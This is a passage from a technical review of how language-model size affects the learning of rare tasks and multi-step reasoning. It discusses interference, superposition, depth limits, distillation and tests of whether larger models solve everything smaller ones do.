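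Longer gaps between injections lowered every network's final performance on the rare task, but much more so in narrow networks. These learned some of the task after each injection and forgot nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks retained enough to keep improving from one injection to the next. The length of the gap hardly affected performance on the common tasks. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks of varying complexity, medium-width networks learned the rare task if the gaps were short but failed if they were long.

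The medium-width networks are the most informative because they learn the rare feature when the gaps between injections are short but not when they are long. Their success with short gaps shows that they have enough capacity, and the number of examples was the same, so forgetting between injections must explain their failure with long gaps. The very narrow networks can't represent the rare feature under any schedule, so their forgetting only shows how they return to the solution that the theorem predicts.

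Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a related limit when training models further on new material. A model already close to its capacity could learn something new only by overwriting something old. In other models, mixing in text that the model had generated itself nearly eliminated forgetting.

### The test on language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained five sizes, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models differed mainly in width, which ranged from 64 to 4,096. The smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16.

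Measuring how often a natural task occurs in training text is difficult, so the researchers injected two made-up tasks into the text. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict one of two label tokens, depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. One example is "address analyze pony", where "pony" stands for "true". In the modular-addition task, the model must predict the token whose number equals the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, wrapping around at 100.

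Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and only half of them appeared in training. A model that memorised these 5,000 pairs would still have to guess on the rest. To do better, it would have to infer how the tokens relate to one another, since the numbers themselves were never in its input.

The task frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches, or from 7.8 × 10^−3 to 2.4 × 10^−8 in the paper's units. At the lowest frequency, a model sees each training pair about once over roughly 50,000 batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and also answered the unseen pairs correctly. Only the larger models grokked modular addition, and only when the task was fairly common.

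The effect of model size depended on how often comparison examples appeared in training. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes that had the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task. The larger models only learned faster. With one example per batch, the smaller models' task loss levelled off, one size after another, while the larger models' task loss continued to fall. At this frequency, the larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of compute.

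This qualifies the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal scores whatever their size. Their 12 datasets test reading, general knowledge and school mathematics, which probably draw on fairly common material. Two models that predict ordinary text equally well can still perform very differently on a rare task.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports similar thresholds for factual knowledge mixed into other text. Models begin to learn the facts when model size or the facts' share of the data passes a certain level. The minimum frequency at which a model learns the facts follows a power law in model size.

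Huang and colleagues also repeated the spacing experiment with gaps of up to 100 batches between injections of the comparison task. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the loss on the task, even though the total number of examples stayed the same.

### Features and gradients inside the models

In a model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer's residual stream that ordered the 100 tokens. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another example, the model's answer changed to fit the new value 96% of the time, so the model was using the ordering to answer. For modular addition, they found numbers arranged in circles, as in the clock and pizza networks.

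These features were stronger in larger models and in models that had seen the task more often, and their presence correlated with accuracy on unseen pairs. For the comparison task, however, the researchers compared model sizes at ten examples per batch, where they say size mainly affects the speed of learning. The size comparison therefore shows that smaller models form the feature more slowly, but not that they never form it.

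The last piece of evidence comes from gradients. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers calculated the update that would help the task most. They then measured its cosine similarity to the actual updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. In batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300M model.

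Huang and colleagues also measured the part of the update that came from ordinary text separately. In the 1B model, it was almost exactly at right angles to the task direction, with a similarity of 0.00008 ± 0.02. In the 20M model, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09. They count this overlap as interference, although a positive value would normally mean that ordinary text was helping with the task, because it varied widely from batch to batch, which suggests that it was accidental.

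This evidence is weaker than that from the spacing experiments. It comes from one task and three models, and the spread in the 20M model is nearly as large as the average. Random directions also overlap more in a narrow network than in a wide one. This overlap is part of the proposed mechanism, but we would expect it to make similarities noisier in the 20M model even if interference had nothing to do with the model's failure. The measurements show that ordinary text disturbs the task's neurons more in the small model, but not that this disturbance erases the task.

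### More examples instead of more parameters

Since utility is frequency times strength, a developer can raise it by making a task more common in the training data, without enlarging the model. In the two-task example, increasing the rare task's share from 12% to just over 20% makes its first feature more useful than the common task's second feature, so a network of width 2 keeps it. Smaller OLMo models also learned the comparison task when it was common enough. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a target task may be more efficient than training a bigger model.

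This works best for a few chosen tasks, because the frequencies add up to one and raising one task's share lowers the others'. In the example, the network of width 2 loses the common task's second feature. A developer who wants a model to handle thousands of rare tasks cannot make them all common.

Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of the explanation, alongside limits on what a network can represent and differences in how efficiently models learn from data. They did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters or small models trained far beyond the usual amount of text, and they injected tasks about as frequent as those OLMo normally learns. They varied complexity only in the artificial networks because they had no good way to measure it in natural tasks. Both injected tasks end in a one-token answer, so the experiments do not test whether interference also prevents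 small models from learning long chains of reasoning.

### Keeping every feature with more overlap

According to a rival account, small models do not leave rare features out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers, where m is the network's width, and then tries to reconstruct the list. Some features occur more often than others. The paper varies how much the network uses superposition by changing how the optimiser treats the sizes of the weights.

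With weak superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and left out the rest. Its loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the missing features, so the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. This is essentially the reasoning behind the quantization model.

With strong superposition, the network gave every feature a direction, and the loss came from the overlaps between directions. For n directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

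(n − m) / (m × (n − 1))

When the number of features n is much larger than the width m, the squared overlap between features is close to 1/m. For 10,000 features, it is 0.0099 at a width of 100 and 0.0049 at a width of 200. Doubling the width roughly halves the squared overlap, and the loss falls in proportion. The loss followed this pattern across a wide range of feature frequencies, although it fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest. At the same width, networks with strong superposition had a lower loss than those with weak superposition.

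Suppose a rare feature is present at strength 1, along with 25 other features. Their overlaps with it add random noise of about √(25/m) to its reading, where m is the model's width. The reading is typically off by 0.5 at a width of 100 and by 0.25 at a width of 400, so the smaller model often misreads the feature even though it represents it.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The average squared overlap between its rows fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^−0.91.

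This is good evidence of strong superposition in the final table, but weaker evidence of it in the rest of the model. A vocabulary has some 50,000 tokens, and by Liu and colleagues' formula, a width of 512 allows at most about 131,000 directions that all overlap equally little. Abstract features may number in the millions, so a small model might represent every token and still drop many concepts. Liu and colleagues' artificial network also has no transformer layers, and they acknowledge that processing in those layers must contribute to the loss.

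In a later position paper, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add a term for depth:

L = L0 + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_l/l

Here l is the number of layers and the c's are constants. Liu and Gore attribute the 1/l term to layers that do similar jobs and average out one another's errors. Since the parameter count N is about 12 × m² × l, a model with the best balance of width and depth has a size penalty proportional to N^(−1/3). The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues are both close to one third, a better match than the quantization model gives for data. But this match does not prove that the mechanism is right, and Liu and Gore treat the theory as a hypothesis that needs more work.

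Their formula also implies that unlimited data cannot always make up for a model's small size. With exponents of one third, a model less than an eighth the size of a compute-optimal one can never match its loss. This scaling-law argument doesn't show that small models drop rare tasks, because a model that represents every feature but does so inaccurately would also fall short.

### A width at which dropping stops

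Both accounts could be right at different widths. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the reconstruction network on 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented one group of features with clear directions and left the rest almost entirely unrepresented. As the width increased, the unrepresented group shrank, and above a critical width it disappeared.

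Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Keeping it adds noise, which is worse when more features are active at once but declines as the network widens. The critical width is where the two costs are about equal. If E features are active on average out of n, it is proportional to

E × log(n/E)

For 50 out of 10,000, this is about 265, times a constant that the formula doesn't specify. The loss fell slowly with width below the critical width, and roughly as 1/m above it. When some features were rarer than others, the network learned the rarer ones last, and the critical width was larger.

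The strict cutoff at N features in the theorem by Huang and colleagues is partly a result of using a linear network. A linear network has no step, such as zeroing negative values, that could filter out the noise from overlapping features. Guo and colleagues point out that it can keep at most as many features as it has dimensions. The nonlinear networks kept more features than they had dimensions, even below the critical width. This limitation doesn't apply to the OLMo experiments, because those models are ordinary transformers, which are nonlinear.

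Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width, the models' loss stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. Guo and colleagues did not look inside language models, and they only know that the transition occurs for the kind of network and loss they studied.

### Telling the two apart

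The accounts make different predictions about a rare feature that a large model represents. If a smaller model has dropped the feature, no direction in its activations should track the feature on new text better than a direction in an untrained network does. If the smaller model stores the feature with overlap, some direction should track it imperfectly, and more accurately when few other features are active. Before searching for such a direction, researchers would have to show that their method can recover faint features they had planted in a small model.

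Losses on rare tasks offer a second test, since dropping predicts that the loss stays near its starting level in all models below some size, while overlap predicts gradual improvement as size increases. The results for the comparison task with one example per batch fit dropping better, because the smaller models' losses levelled off. But they levelled off at different values, not all at the level of guessing, so some of these models may have kept part of what the task requires. The spacing results are harder to explain by overlap alone, because a fixed amount of overlap doesn't account for why models learn less from the same number of examples when they are further apart. Overlap could still cause the forgetting, though, because an update for a common feature will also disturb a rare feature that shares part of its direction.

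If small models drop rare features, a larger model has the smaller model's features plus rarer ones. If small models instead represent features with overlap, both models have nearly the same features, and the larger one recovers them more accurately. Feature containment would then hold in both directions, and extra features would not explain the larger model's extra abilities. Neither account implies functional containment, since different algorithms can use the same features.

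Dropping leads to containment only if both models trained on the same mixture of tasks. In the two-task example, a network of width 2 trained with the rare task at 25% keeps that task's first feature. A network of width 3 trained with the rare task at 2% uses all three dimensions for the common task. The wider network therefore lacks a feature that the narrower one has, and it will fail on the rare task, which the narrower one can largely do.

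## How model size affects multi-step reasoning

Interference can keep a small model from learning a task it has the capacity to represent. Multi-step problems add another limit, because some steps cannot begin until others have finished. How much model size matters for these problems depends on whether the model does all the steps inside one forward pass or writes them out.

### Why dependent steps need later layers

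To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by reasoning, a model has to find that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. If layer 10 adds "Texas" to the residual stream, the model can look up the capital only in layer 11 or later. Even if layer 5 also stores the state capitals, it has already run. More width lets a layer do more lookups at once, which helps with a question such as whether Dallas is larger than Lyon, but not when one lookup needs the result of another.

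In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas sentence. They replaced the MLP blocks with a trained approximation built from millions of features, many of which people can interpret, and measured how strongly the active features influenced one another. The main path was:

1. "Dallas" activates features that represent Texas.
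2. The word "capital" activates features that favor naming a capital city.
3. Both groups together activate features that raise the logit of "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state as an intermediate result. They also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas, which suggests that the model combines reasoning with a memorised association. The approximation does not capture everything the model does, and the researchers estimated that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that a deployed model can reason in two steps within one pass, but not at what size this becomes possible.

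A model with enough layers to answer a two-step question can still fail if it completes the first step too late. Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models often produced the intermediate answer only after the layers that could have done the second lookup. When the researchers copied the late representation back into an earlier layer, the model answered many of the failed questions correctly.

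In the GPT-3 family, larger models knew more facts than smaller ones but were no better at combining them to answer two-hop questions. Press and colleagues found that models of all sizes failed about 40% of the two-hop questions for which they could answer both component questions separately.

### What fixed depth rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The proof assumes that the transformer's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

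*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a chain that this rules out. Suppose five people sit in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them in one of a few fixed ways. If TC0 is smaller than the complexity class NC1, which most experts believe but nobody has proved, then no transformer of fixed depth can work out where a given person ends up for lists of every length.

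The limit disappears if the network's depth can grow slowly with the length of the list. The network can then combine the instructions in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and so on, so eight instructions take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers can solve such problems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, even when the extra depth comes from repeating one block of layers. In separate work, they proved how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what transformers can compute.

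| What grows with the input length n | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only problems in TC0 |
| Depth, in proportion to log n | Follow any list of rearrangements; tell whether a path connects two points in a network |
| Written steps, in proportion to log n | Little more than without them |
| Written steps, in proportion to n | Follow any list of rearrangements |
| Written steps, as a polynomial in n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

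The proofs of what transformers can do use an idealised form of attention, which splits its weight evenly among the best matches. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. None of these theorems gives the number of steps at which a particular model fails. They suggest that greater size helps with long chains in a single pass mainly by adding depth, which developers increase much more slowly than parameter count. The largest Pythia model has about 600 times as many parameters outside its vocabulary tables as the smallest, but only six times as many layers.

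Combining steps in pairs takes little capacity when the steps rearrange five people in a row, because there are only 120 possible rearrangements. Combining facts in pairs takes much more. To combine "instructor of" with "teacher of" before identifying whose instructor the question is about, a network has to represent the answer for every person it has stored facts about. Starting from the named person and looking up one fact at a time takes less capacity, but each lookup needs a later layer than the one before.

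### Learning chains of facts

Yao and colleagues trained transformers to follow such chains in one pass. They used the 12-layer design of the smallest GPT-2 model and trained it from random parameters on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". Their larger dataset had 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations linking each person to people in the next group. The training text contained all the facts and a sample of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The network then had to answer new questions with a single name.

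It learned to do this for chains of two, three and four facts, but longer chains took far more training questions. The table gives the smallest number tested that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%.

| Facts in the chain | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

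Even with one million training questions on four-fact chains, the network reached only 6.3% accuracy, mainly because there were so many ways to combine relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, the network learned four-fact chains from 20,000 questions. Longer chains required a smaller share of the possible questions, so the network was doing more than memorising answers, although 20,000 was also the smallest number tested for two-fact chains.

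Yao and colleagues studied how the network answered by patching the residual stream at the last token of the question, using a replacement from another question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person affected the answer mainly in layer 1, changing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people in deeper layers still. The network was therefore looking up one person after another. It had to do this at the end of the question because the relations come before the name, and a transformer processing "teacher of the instructor of" cannot use the "Jennifer" that follows.

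Shallower networks had trouble with longer chains. The next table shows accuracy on a smaller dataset. Each column uses enough training questions for the 12-layer network to succeed.

| Layers | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The amount of data differs between columns, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Removing layers also removes parameters, and this experiment does not separate the two effects, but the patching results make depth the more likely explanation.

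Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. Suppose Alice knows the relations in a question and Bob knows the name at the end of it. Alice can compute everything up to the name by herself. Bob can compute the rest if she sends him what each attention head carries over from her part of the question to the four tokens at the end. With L layers, H heads per layer, width d and p bits per number, that is 4 × L × H × d × p bits. For some sets of relations, chains of k steps can produce at least 1.5^k different mappings from people to answers, and Alice needs more than k/2 bits to specify which one she has. Therefore

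L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

The proof assumes that where the heads attend does not depend on the name, since otherwise Alice could not work out what to send.

This bound is far too weak to explain the experiment. For a network of width 768 with 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the bound even for chains of more than a million facts. The bound implies only that the required depth must eventually grow in proportion to the chain's length if everything else stays fixed. The network needed four or five layers for a four-fact chain because of the method it learned and how much one layer can look up.

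Once the network had enough layers, making it larger did not reduce the need for data. Yao and colleagues repeated the test with the two next larger GPT-2 designs, the larger of which had 770 million parameters, six times as many as the original network. On the smaller dataset, all three sizes needed 20,000 questions for three-fact chains and 80,000 for four-fact chains, the smallest tested amounts that were enough. The larger networks had only one run per setting, and testing amounts in between might have revealed a small advantage for them.

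When the network was trained on two-fact chains first, then three-fact and finally four-fact chains were added, it needed only 100,000 four-fact questions instead of two million. Mixing the shorter questions in from the start gave only modest gains. In the ordered runs, the first lookup formed in the early layers, and later training stages added further lookups on top of it. This fits Minniti and colleagues' idea of conditional complexity, that a skill becomes easier to learn once the network has the parts that skill requires.

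These results don't settle whether deeper networks functionally contain shallower ones. The two-layer network answered 31% of new two-fact questions correctly, where guessing would give 2%, so it had learned something general, but nobody examined how it found the answers. The deeper networks contain its method if it used an early, unreliable version of their lookups, but may not if it combined relations in some other way.

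### When extra parameters stop helping

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained facts but no questions. Each fact had the form "entity, relation, entity". One dataset had about 310,000 facts from Freebase, a public database. The others were artificial graphs of up to 100,000 facts, in which some facts followed from others by hidden rules of two to four steps. For example, a rule might be that if place A neighbours place B, and B is in region C, then A is also in C. They withheld some of the facts that a model could deduce and tested whether it picked the right entity from ten options.

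Larger models always fitted the training facts better, but after long training the largest ones did worse on the withheld facts than medium-sized ones. In the version of their paper published at the ICML conference in 2026, Wang and colleagues claim that a larger model can match the best result, although the extra size is not needed to reach it, and that the larger model gets worse only if training continues until it overfits.

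The models trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each, or about 100 passes over the largest artificial graphs. Language-model developers rarely repeat their text that often. All model sizes also used the same learning rate and no weight decay, so the point at which large models began to overfit may depend on these settings.

Their more useful result concerns the smallest model that reaches the best score. They relate its size to what they call graph search entropy:

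entropy = number of entities × (log λ + relation entropy)

λ, the largest eigenvalue of the graph's connection table, is the effective number of ways a walk through the graph can continue at each step. The relation entropy measures uncertainty about the type of the next link. Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, and each step involves 3 bits of uncertainty about the next entity and 2 about the relation. The graph's entropy is then 50,000 bits. The best model size rose by about 124 parameters per bit, so 50,000 more bits would raise it by about 6 million parameters. The straight line accounted for 85% of the variation across the artificial graphs and came close for the Freebase data.

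That is 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 bits per parameter in Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work on memorising facts. Wang and colleagues point out that their figure measures how complicated the graph is to search, whereas the earlier one measures how much information a model stores. They also named entities with random numbers, which removes the hints in real names, and they warn that their results do not apply directly to ordinary text.

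It is also unclear how much multi-step reasoning the test requires. The nine wrong options were random entities, so a model could often rule some out as the wrong kind of thing. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and loss but did not look for intermediate results inside the models. The patching experiments by Yao and colleagues are better evidence of multi-step reasoning, though they used a simpler task.

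### Written reasoning from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

When a model writes out a step, it can use all its layers again for the next one. Success on long chains of reasoning then depends less on the number of layers and more on how reliably the model carries out each step.

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how this reliability changes with model size. They tested five models, with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much larger R1 model. The models had to add n whole numbers between 0 and 100, check whether n brackets were properly nested, tell whether a string of n binary digits contained an even number of ones, or find the element at a given position in a list of n numbers. They used values of n from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at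 each value.

The probability of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with n:

p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

The "floor" is the success rate on very large problems, and the "start" is the rate the curve approaches as n goes to zero. The scale ν is the number of additional elements that shrinks the gap between the success rate and the floor to about 37% of its previous size. On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. If the floor were zero and the start were 100%, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%.

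We would expect exponential decay if errors occur independently at each step. If a model makes a mistake on each number with a small probability ε, it gets through n numbers with probability close to e^(−εn), which gives ν = 1/ε. This would mean that the smallest model makes a mistake on about 3.8% of the numbers it adds and the largest on about 0.3%. These are only effective error rates, because Laber and colleagues did not examine individual steps and models can correct their own mistakes.

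The scale grew with the parameter count N as

ν ∝ N^0.69

with a 95% range of 0.53 to 0.85 for the exponent. Doubling the parameters therefore makes ν about 1.6 times as large. The other three tasks also gave average estimates between 0 and 1, so each doubling buys less than a doubling of problem size.

This steady improvement can look sudden on a test whose problems are all the same length, as with the exact-match scores that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. If we start with a model at ν = 26.4 and double its parameters five times, the success rate on sums of 100 numbers rises from 2% to 10%, 23%, 41%, 57% and 71%. On sums of 500 numbers, the first three sizes would all score below 0.1%.

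The exponent ν does not isolate the effect of size. DeepSeek built the four smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen models and the largest from Meta's Llama, which has a different tokenizer and pretraining. The two smallest also started from versions of Qwen specialised for mathematics. Laber and colleagues acknowledge that the change of base family may affect their estimates. On the bracket task, some of the smaller models' failures were responses that gave no answer. The researchers stopped each response at 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished reasoning as wrong, so ν partly measures the ability to finish within that limit.

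Correct solutions were about the same length in larger and smaller models. Their length grew with problem size as a power law, and neither its starting level nor its exponent changed much with the parameter count. For example, when the position-finding lists doubled in length, solutions became about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long in models of every size. One explanation Laber and colleagues consider is that solving a problem takes a certain number of operations whatever the model's size. Similar lengths could also mean that models of all sizes follow much the same written procedure, some more accurately than others. That would favor functional containment, but different procedures can take the same number of tokens.

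Better training can also outweigh a difference in size, as with LLaMA-13B and GPT-3. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) asked models to combine facts from different places in invented documents. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 5 of 15 trials, while the older Llama 2 model with 13 billion succeeded in 1 of 15. That is too few trials to measure the gap precisely.

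### Teaching small models to reason

DeepSeek trained its small models by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. For the original R1 report of January 2025, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, and trained the small models to reproduce them. The 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 28.9% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, on an average attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that did not use long written reasoning, solved 9.3%.

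In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The scores are the average percentage of problems solved per attempt.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
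| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test, although the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model can evidently represent a better method for solving these problems than the one it found through its own reinforcement learning. Size therefore affects reasoning partly by affecting which methods a model discovers during training. A small model needs enough capacity to carry out a method, but it can learn one from a larger model even if it was too small to find it.

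Neither method settles how much of the reasoning was already present after pretraining. Yue and colleagues tried to find out in 2025 with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

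Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when allowed many. They concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves. Distilled models, by contrast, solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts.

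One objection is that allowing many attempts also rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. A model that can rule out most of the numbers will do much better. Wen and colleagues responded in 2025 with a measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. By this measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. Another language model judges the reasoning, however, and it can make mistakes.

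In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning can never add anything, but it does not show what such training could add to a model straight after pretraining, because the starting model was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. Laber and colleagues noted in September 2026 that how much reinforcement learning contributes is still debated.

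If a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and no prompt makes it reliable, it does not have the ability, but a little further training may be enough to produce it. A fair test of containment should therefore give both models the same kind of further training. If a distilled small model solves a problem that a larger base model fails, the difference may come entirely from the distillation.

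### Whether scale restructures reasoning

Anderson (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Geometry of Thought*, that size changes how models represent reasoning and does so differently in each field. Anderson had Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion) write out answers to questions in law, science, mathematics and programming, and recorded the final layer's activations at each token.

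The main measure is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation among these activations. In law, it fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, a drop the paper calls crystallization. It stayed at 501 in mathematics, barely changed in science (237 to 235), and fell from 115 to 92 in programming. On legal questions, the changes in activations between the start and end of an answer also pointed in more similar directions in the larger model, with an average cosine of 0.94, compared with 0.72 in the smaller one.

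Anderson calculated the count of directions from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything. The count therefore describes how varied the model's representations of the prompts are at that point, not the reasoning that follows. That variety could affect the reasoning, but so could many other things about the prompts.

The figures also depend on the amount of data. The programming set had 164 prompts, and 164 points can vary along at most 163 directions, so the set's small size partly explains its low count. The mathematics set had 7,473 prompts. The value of 501 appears for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both models. In all three cases, the ratio of the variation across prompts to the variation within one answer is also the same, at 9.82. Such exact agreement suggests a limit in the calculation. The paper's discussion gives a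 different ratio for law in the smaller model, about 1.1.

The activations also "zig-zag" from token to token in every field and at both sizes, with a cosine of about −0.4 between one change and the next. The cosine would be about −0.5 if the activations at successive tokens were unrelated, because the activation at the middle token ends one change and starts the next, and so enters the two with opposite signs. The measured value is close to this, so the zig-zag may have little to do with reasoning, though Anderson takes it to be a basic property of reasoning in transformers.

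Anderson also trained a small network to predict the last activation of an answer from the first ones. On simpler legal questions, a decoder could recover the right answer from these predictions 63.6% of the time, about ten percentage points better than the baselines. The experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model, so it does not test the effect of the supposed change at 70 billion. The result suggests that some information about the answer is present before the model writes its reasoning, which could mean either that the model has already worked out the answer or that easy cues in the prompt reveal it.

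The study compares only two models, which differ in version, depth and width, so it cannot show a sudden transition or attribute the differences to size alone. Anderson also did not change any activations to see whether the answers changed. The larger model might represent legal questions more compactly but still reason about them by the same steps as the smaller one. To find out, researchers would need to test both models on the same legal questions, using the kind of patching that revealed the chain of lookups in the GPT-2 networks.

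## Whether larger models solve every problem that smaller ones solve

Researchers can test behavioural containment without examining the models' internals, because it concerns only their answers. They give a small model and a large one the same problems, then sort the problems into four groups according to whether both models, only the small one, only the large one, or neither solved them. Under strict containment, the small model solves no problem that the large one fails.

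That cell will almost never be empty in practice. Suppose a large model solves each problem with probability 0.9 and a small one with probability 0.7, independently of each other. If each gets one attempt, the expected result is:

| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 63% | 27% |
| Large model wrong | 7% | 3% |

Suppose a large model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, a small model has a 70% chance, and their attempts are independent. Only the small model would solve 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, of the problems, although the large model is better at every one of them. A second copy of the large model would solve 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of the problems while the first copy failed on them. Judged by this raw count, the large model would seem to cover the small model's abilities better than its own.

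Repeating the test helps, but small leads can still arise by chance. If both models try each problem ten times, the small one comes out ahead on about 7% of the problems, but it leads by four or more successes on only about 0.06%. Researchers therefore have to require a clear margin or work out how many leads chance alone would produce. The seed baseline estimates that number by comparing models that differ only in their random seeds.

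A reversal is a problem on which the smaller model does better. Even one that survives this check may not show that the larger model lacks an ability, since a model can have an ability without showing it under a given prompt. The three possible causes respond differently to further testing:

| Cause of the reversal | With many runs and seeds | With other fair prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Disappears | Not needed |
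| Changed default behaviour | Remains | Disappears |
| Missing ability | Remains | Remains |

### Fifty versions of each BERT

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) ran the first careful test in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (This is a different Zhong from the one who studied the clock and pizza networks.) They used BERT, a Google transformer that, after fine-tuning, sorts text into categories rather than writing answers. They compared five sizes, from MINI (4 layers, width 256) to LARGE (24 layers, width 1,024). They pretrained each size with ten random seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 50 versions of each size for every task.

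In the main task, MNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A single LARGE model did worse than a single BASE model, the next size down, on 4.5% of the items and better on 7%. But two BASE models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds disagreed on about 8% of the items, while their overall accuracy differed by 0.1 points. Each was therefore right where the other was wrong on up to about 4% of the items, so nearly all the items on which LARGE did worse could reflect noise from fine-tuning.

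To separate real losses from noise, Zhong and colleagues did the following:

1. For each item, they calculated the share of versions of each size that got it right.
2. They counted the items on which the larger size trailed by at least a chosen margin, such as 0.4.
3. They reshuffled the models into two groups, each half large and half small. Both groups have the same expected accuracy on every item, so any gap between them is luck. They counted the gaps of the same margin here too.
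4. They subtracted the second count from the first.

They proved that, if the runs are independent, the result does not on average exceed the true share of items on which the larger size is worse. When the larger size is at least as good on an item, the reshuffled groups show a false deficit at least as often as the real comparison does, so the subtraction removes at least as many false reversals as the first count contained.

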